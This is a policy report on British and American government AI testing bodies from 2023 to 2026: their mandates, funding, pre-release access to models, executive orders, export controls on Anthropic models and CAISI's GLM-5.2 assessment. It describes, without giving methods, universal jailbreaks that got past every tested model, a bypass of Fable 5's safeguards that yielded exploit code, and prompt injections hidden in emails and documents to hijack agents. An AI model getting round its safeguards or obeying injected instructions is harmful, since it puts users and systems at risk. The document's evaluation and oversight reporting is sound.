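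The weakness of the arrangement became clear on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It may have been an exception, since the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

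Later that month, however, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government replied that the institute continued to work closely with Washington and both companies.

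The US government soon reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed this the next day and said that the institute's scientists were already evaluating the latest generation of models, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

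Britain had recovered its access through diplomacy and could lose it the same way. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping to bring ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

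### Staff, money and the National Cyber Security Centre

Developers have reason to cooperate with an institute whose staff can tell them something they do not know. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, has also served as the prime minister's adviser on AI. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in early 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. De Zoete now leads the institute with Nate Burnikell.

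In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, and £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's annual budget was already about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to figures in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Computing power also attracts researchers, and the founding paper promised the institute priority use of the national AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol.

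The institute also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that uses the agency's cyber findings to advise businesses. Both put their names to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the press release that accompanied Narayan's October speech. The government is working with both bodies on how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, as IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* explains. Any duty to report may apply to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, but not to the developers whose models were used in it.

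### The Trends Report and the November letter

The institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests in fields that included cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung described the trends report as the most robust public evidence from any government body on how quickly frontier AI was advancing. This was the institute's assessment of its own work, but few governments had the access to attempt anything similar.

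The findings on safeguards were mixed. The time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to hours. Yet they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied from company to company, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*. A safeguard that holds for several hours will stop a casual user but may only delay a determined group, particularly if one member can pass the method on to the rest.

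The institute was more pessimistic a year later. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026, its directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times published these passages in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter is consistent with the Trends Report because safeguards against current misuse can improve while nobody knows how to control a system that helps build its own successors, which was the directors' main concern.

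Burnham responded immediately to the letter, quoting it to MPs and announcing a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The institute published the letter at his request. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* noted that AI had seemed peripheral to him when he took office, and that he became seriously concerned about it only after the letter and a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

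### The promise of a statutory footing

Before the institute was renamed, the Labour government elected in 2024 promised to put it on a statutory footing. The promise came in the government's response to a report by the Commons science committee, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Ministers also agreed in that response that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, and said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. ControlAI, a campaign group, says the government also promised the institute a statutory footing in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a strategy for economic growth through AI.

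Ministers promised the institute a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. An act to do this could have protected the institute from abolition without giving it the power to demand access to models. Any requirement to provide access would have come from the separate rules for companies.

Neither part became law. Britain continued to leave AI to existing regulators, each in its own field. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* was written while ministers were still drafting a bill. It praises that approach for its adaptability but warns that many of these regulators lack the money, powers and expertise to deal with general-purpose models. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single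 regulator.

Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. In the openDemocracy article *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

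On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed proposal so far. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator would be able to require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

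Burnham's announcements twelve days later included no such bill. He promised instead to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and bring data centres and managed IT providers under its rules. The bill would not give the institute the right to examine models.

### Would a statute help?

Supporters of a statute can point to September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release tests. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote afterwards that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Commons committee adds that cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or act when its own safety assessment differs from the institute's.

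A British right of access would have limits. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but a developer whose own government had told it not to share the model could obey both governments by releasing it late in Britain, or not at all. In that case, the law would strengthen ministers' bargaining position without giving the institute earlier access. It could also annoy the American government. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested after the Mythos 5.1 episode that Britain's regulation of online speech was already a reason for American companies to limit their dealings with Britain.

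The arguments for keeping the arrangement informal are speed and trust. The institute published its Mythos findings within a week, and it saw unfinished safeguards that a company might hesitate to show anyone who could punish it. A legal right of access would probably cover a finished model and specified documents, but much of what helped the testers in 2025 came from working alongside developers.

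This is a good argument against making the institute the regulator, as ControlAI would like. It is a weaker argument against the committee's plan, which gives the powers to a different body. Under that plan, some developers might still become more guarded, knowing that the institute's evidence could lead the regulator to block a release. They could hold back less if the regulator could demand the evidence anyway.

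A statute looks more useful for protecting the institute's independence from ministers. The prime minister can move the institute or change its priorities, and nothing obliges it to publish a finding that embarrasses the government. An act could fix its core tasks, require regular reports to Parliament and protect its directors from dismissal over an unwelcome result. Parliament could pass such an act without the consent of an American company or the White House. The act would, however, reduce flexibility. If Parliament had written the 2023 priorities into law, ministers could not have dropped bias by announcement, but they might also have had to wait for a new act before asking the institute to work on international standards.

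Legal powers alone would not make the tests more informative about AI in everyday use. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for statutory powers and also for evaluations in the settings where people use AI, carried out with the regulators of those sectors.

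## The United States centre from 2023 to 2026

The American centre has had three names in three years but only two substantially different mandates. The Trump administration rewrote the centre's tasks in June 2025, when it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept the new tasks almost word for word in autumn 2026, when the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress has never written the tasks into law, so the executive could make both changes without legislation.

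### The tasks of 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) assigned work to NIST two days before the institute was announced. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI systems. According to a summary by the law firm Brownstein, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the work included supplements to NIST's existing guidance, one on generative AI for its risk framework and one on secure software development, and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities. NIST published four drafts in April 2024, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

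The new institute was to support this work. Besides the standards, content authentication and testing environments described earlier, the Commerce Department asked it to address the "known impacts" of AI and to align its work with that of institutes in allied countries (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Another law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), lists two further social aims, reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy. Xavier reported at the time, in *US To Establish AI Safety Institute*, that the institute would also run evaluations itself, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

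Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director. Congress provided $10 million for the institute in its spending legislation for 2024, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*.

In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. It made the institute the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing of models before and after release, and directed it to seek early tests of at least two frontier models. The tests were to cover cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act maliciously on its own. The memorandum defined the institute's job more clearly than the founding announcement had, but gave it no power to make developers take part.

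### The rewriting of June 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on taking office in January 2025. His replacement order (Federal Register, 2025) told officials to identify actions taken under the old order that conflicted with the new AI policy, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them. The institute survived, though it narrowly escaped large cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, and the government left it out of an AI summit in Paris. Axios expected the institute's new name to keep the word "safety" (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025), but it did not.

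The Commerce Department announced the new mandate in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Lutnick complained that earlier policy had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The release listed six tasks, and the word "safety" does not appear in any of their descriptions.

| Task | November 2023 | June 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
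| Testing models | Test environments and evaluations, including red-teaming | Unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable" national security risks | Unchanged |
| Standards | Standards for safety, security and testing | Security guidelines; help for industry with voluntary standards | Unchanged |
| Work with developers | Partnerships with industry | Voluntary agreements; industry's main contact in government | Unchanged |
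| Work abroad | Alignment with allied institutes | Guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation; US dominance of standards | Unchanged |
| Comparing US and adversaries' systems | None | Capabilities, adoption and the state of competition | Unchanged |
| Backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | None | Evaluations and assessments | Unchanged |
| Discrimination and privacy | Included | Gone | Gone |
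| Content authentication | Included | Gone | Gone |

The tasks that remained became narrower. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of demonstrable risks, but omits the autonomous behaviour included in Biden's memorandum. Because the examples are introduced with "such as", the centre could still study autonomous behaviour, but nothing in the text suggests that it will.

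The institute's international task changed most. In 2023 it was to bring its methods closer to those of allied countries. In 2025 it was to protect American companies from foreign regulators, including those of allies, while also judging how the companies' products compared with Chinese ones. A body with both jobs can test models honestly, but readers have more reason to check its methods.

The current list on NIST's page keeps all six tasks, but "SI" has replaced "AI", and general references to NIST staff have replaced mentions of its Information Technology Laboratory, the division that does much of the agency's other AI work. The new term comes from a directive that Trump signed in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses people at every mental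 task, but the directive applies the term to all AI, so the centre's remit did not shift towards more powerful systems. The directive covers official communications, websites and non-statutory documents, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The centre was easy to rename because its name and tasks existed only in such documents.

### The AI Action Plan

Most of the centre's current work follows the AI Action Plan, a White House strategy of 23 July 2025 with more than 90 recommended actions. NIST said it had a role in over 25 of them when it presented its AI programme in March 2026. The plan calls for national security evaluations, security standards for AI data centres, and guidelines for federal agencies to test AI systems themselves. It also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

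Under one action in the plan, NIST is to study whether Chinese frontier models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and follow its censorship. It is to publish evaluations "as appropriate", so officials can withhold a result without departing from the plan.

By March 2026 the centre had issued draft guidance on automated evaluations, along with related publications on statistical models and on monitoring AI after deployment. It had also received about 400 responses to a request for information on securing AI agents, and was preparing advice for developers on preventing distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of another company's model. NIST says it has since relaunched its AI Consortium, which brings in outside organisations, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

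The request for guidelines for agencies led to a partnership with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out different models. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that, under the March 2026 agreement, CAISI helps the GSA choose benchmarks, interpret results and test models in real government work. The two bodies also plan checklists for other agencies.

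This work could influence companies more than CAISI's voluntary guidance does, because developers want government contracts. At the time, the GSA was drafting a contract clause that would let the government test suppliers' systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The partnership announcement did not mention the clause, and FedScoop could not determine whether CAISI's tests would look for ideology or whether anyone would publish the results. Testing for ideology would mean judging a model's opinions, a very different task from measuring how much it helps with weapons.

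### What developers agreed to

The institute made its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

The agreements give the centre access to models before release and let it continue testing afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards for tests of dangerous capabilities. According to NIST's March presentation, its memoranda with partners also waive the terms of service that would otherwise forbid testers from jailbreaking a model. The centre shares its results confidentially, which helps developers repair their safeguards but leaves the public to rely on what developers choose to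 disclose.

Testing can also take place in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies join through the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI chairs. In March the other members came from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The centre's own mandate mentions only unclassified evaluations, so it depends on these partners for the most sensitive questions.

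Separate research agreements give the centre private benchmarks and data on how AI is spreading. The partners include METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and RAND, a policy research organisation. In March CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The voluntary system therefore produces steady work, but the count does not show how deep the tests went or whether any developer delayed a model because of one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with finding none. CAISI may have found faults that the companies left out,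 but their documentation gives no evidence of this.

Later in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. Transformer's sources said that testing continued, and the removal does not show that the agreements ended.

### A published test: GLM-5.2

The centre's published assessments since 2025 have concentrated on Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detailed account of its methods. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released that model on 16 June.

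GLM-5.2 has open weights, so CAISI downloaded it and ran it on its own cloud servers without needing an agreement with the developer. For the American models in the comparison, CAISI used versions that lacked outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but kept the refusals that developers had trained into them.

The table gives a selection of the results. Scores are percentages, with the reported margin after each.

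| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Difficult capture-the-flag tasks | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
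| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in public code | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

GLM-5.2 roughly matched the American models on science questions and on school-level competition mathematics, where every model scored at least 95%. It fell well behind in cybersecurity and on PortBench, a private test built by CAISI. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability lay between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and the PortBench result is good evidence against this because developers cannot train on a private benchmark.

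To place models on a single scale, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model succeeds is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. For the overall scale, CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On its charts, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, a model 400 points stronger should solve about 91% of them (ten in eleven).

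By this measure GLM-5.2 was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. On a separate scale for cyber tasks it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The formula describes a model's ability with one number, but GLM-5.2's results were very uneven, so the average would mislead both a buyer who wants help with mathematics and an official worried about hacking. The separate cyber scale helps the official.

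In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit and were not worded maliciously. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model read while working as an agent. None of the 31 public attacks took control of GLM-5.2, although attacks that an automated system tailored to the model did better.

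A determined user could run the model privately and strip out its refusals, so the tests give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it. The capability scores may also be too low, because CAISI limited each attempt on PortBench and the capture-the-flag tasks to a million weighted tokens, with text the model reads weighted less than text it writes.

Within a week, a second assessment followed, in which the centre and its British counterpart tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network described earlier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, it never achieved arbitrary code execution,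 which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The ranking is clear, but the ExploitBench scores are not exact, since GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this report and 21.4% in CAISI's own.

### Leaders and money

The centre did this work under unstable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company, which had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Raman still held both posts in November.

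The technical staff remained strong and included Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Losing two directors left the centre without a settled leader to argue for it while officials decided who should control the testing of frontier models, though it did not necessarily damage the tests.

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a federal loan. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026, with the British institute receiving almost six times as much. The larger figure includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, which CAISI is spreading over two years. Both comparisons put the British institute's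 budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million. Without the loan, CAISI's funding is no higher than when Congress first funded the institute, although it now has more tasks and far more capable models to test. Bills in Congress would raise the budget and write the centre into law.

### The halt to publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that in June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new presidential order. The order gave other agencies the lead in classified cyber testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal linked the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological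 weapons. Those fears could justify withholding attack methods or test questions, but they are a poor reason to withhold every general finding.

The centre still published some research after the halt began. CAISI (2026) finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on 23 July, and the two institutes updated it on 12 August. Either the pause had ended or officials had made an exception for Chinese models, since an American administration has little reason to hide their weaknesses. But the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and late that month the centre's page still carried the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news. Most likely, publication resumed for a few weeks in the summer and then stopped again.

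Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the Action Plan had specifically requested this work. The GLM-5.2 report supports his complaint because it covers only capabilities, security and safeguards, while CAISI's earlier work on DeepSeek had also examined Communist Party narratives.

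### The move to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre about six months earlier, according to The Information (via Reuters and CNA). A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

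In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. No published text records this change. The mission list still describes the centre as a NIST body that works with the White House technology office as one of several partners, so the mandate alone does not show who now directs the work.

Critics fear that political staff will change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

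Events in 2026 give the second view some support. The centre tested one of Anthropic's models days before the administration imposed export controls on the company's systems, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision. Staff who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross would at least have a better chance of explaining a result before the president acts on it.

But Cairncross is also one of the officials who reportedly ordered the halt to publishing. The centre had no legal independence under Commerce, since the White House could already dismiss its director and suppress its reports. The move makes that control more direct. The centre may well gain influence inside the government while telling the public less. An official who privately receives an unwelcome finding about an American model has no duty to release it or act on it.

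## The US order of June 2026 on access before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them to outside partners. It deals with one kind of risk, a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in judging that risk.

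Officials had argued over the plan for months. Some had publicly compared it to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump cancelled a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, PBS reported. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the signed order cut the government's period of access from the May draft's 90 days to 30 (some industry officials wanted 14) and added the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult.

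### What the order says

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability. A model that scores above a threshold is a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to these models.

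The director of the NSA makes the determination. Read literally, the order's wording refers to the choice of threshold, but according to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, it also covers the designation of individual models. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that the test could depend on what a model can do, whereas previous federal thresholds depended on the computing power used to train it.

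| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps develop the benchmark and framework; its director makes the determination |
| Treasury | Helps develop both; leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches |
| CISA | Helps develop both; advises the NSA director on the determination |
| National cyber director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the design and on the determination |
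| NIST | Advises on the design, through its director |
| The centre at NIST | None stated |

NIST therefore has a say in how the system works, but the NSA director does not have to consult it on the determination. The benchmark does not cover biological and chemical weapons, which are part of the centre's mission.

### A model's path through the process

This example shows how the process would run under the order for a developer that plans to give a new model to a group of outside companies on 1 October and to the public some weeks later.

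1. During development, the company asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. It may decline to ask, and the order gives no agency the power to demand the model.
2. The government applies its classified benchmark. The agencies share their assessment "as appropriate", and the order provides no appeal. The company may stop cooperating, although the text does not explain how a withdrawal would work.
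3. If the model qualifies, the company gives the government access from 1 September, subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It may decline, or offer less time, because 30 days is a maximum.
4. The company and the government together choose the trusted partners that will receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The company may decline the government's help and choose its own partners.
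5. The company releases the model to its partners on 1 October and to the public later. It needs no permission, even if officials have found something alarming. The order does not say what should follow such a finding.

The order's 30-day period ends when the partners receive the model, although news reports often describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no interval between that date and the public launch, so officials could finish their review before the developer has completed the safeguards for the public version.

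Under the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that departments already hold under other laws. A developer could decline at every step above and still receive a binding order from the Commerce Department, which controls exports.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

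On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used that power to tell Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both use the same underlying technology, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and even Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind, according to its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access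 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* plays down the finding because less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 did very little to hinder attackers. But Anthropic ran those comparisons in its own defence, and it complained in its statement of 12 June that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

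On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reported that the department reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke its commitments. Less than a month after Trump signed an order disclaiming preclearance, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*).

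The centre, then called CAISI, tested Anthropic's fix, a new classifier (a filter that detects dangerous requests) trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic (2026) wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but the company's statement is the only public source for this judgement. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were strong, its view weakens the case for the original ban. Transformer reported that the centre's earlier tests had little influence on the decision to impose it.

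### The delay of GPT-5.6

In late June the White House asked OpenAI, without issuing a formal directive, to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners. All of the partners were American, according to AFP's *OpenAI to launch powerful new GPT-5.6 model publicly on July 9* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected to the process becoming "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no problem with extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

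CAISI had a clearer role in this decision. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, citing Axios, reports that the centre ran additional tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The administration then agreed to a wider release, and the models launched on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited preview. Officials evidently wanted the tests done before they decided, but no published account shows which results mattered or what would have led them to refuse.

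OpenAI's consent is also weak evidence that the process was voluntary. The company received the request within weeks of the ban on Anthropic's models, so it had reason to fear something similar if it refused.

Both episodes happened before the agencies completed the framework at the end of July, so officials were improvising under an order that was only weeks old. A quieter case followed on 21 July, when Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune.

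### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House briefed companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, and that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. Companies that were not at the briefing might have to decide whether to join the framework without having read it.

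The text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House did not answer CBS's questions or give a reason for the delay. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, but Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive".

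More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that unaccountable control of such an important technology would probably cost the government public trust. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September to enforce the request, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

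The government gave its reasons for secrecy on 30 October, when it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of the records, which amount to 60 pages:

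- The framework itself is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government says that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and also cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and the confidentiality of internal advice.
- A draft of the executive order from 24 May is the only record the government lists on its legal authority for the framework.
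- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify the trusted partners cleared to receive a model early. The government says it derived the names from companies' confidential customer lists.

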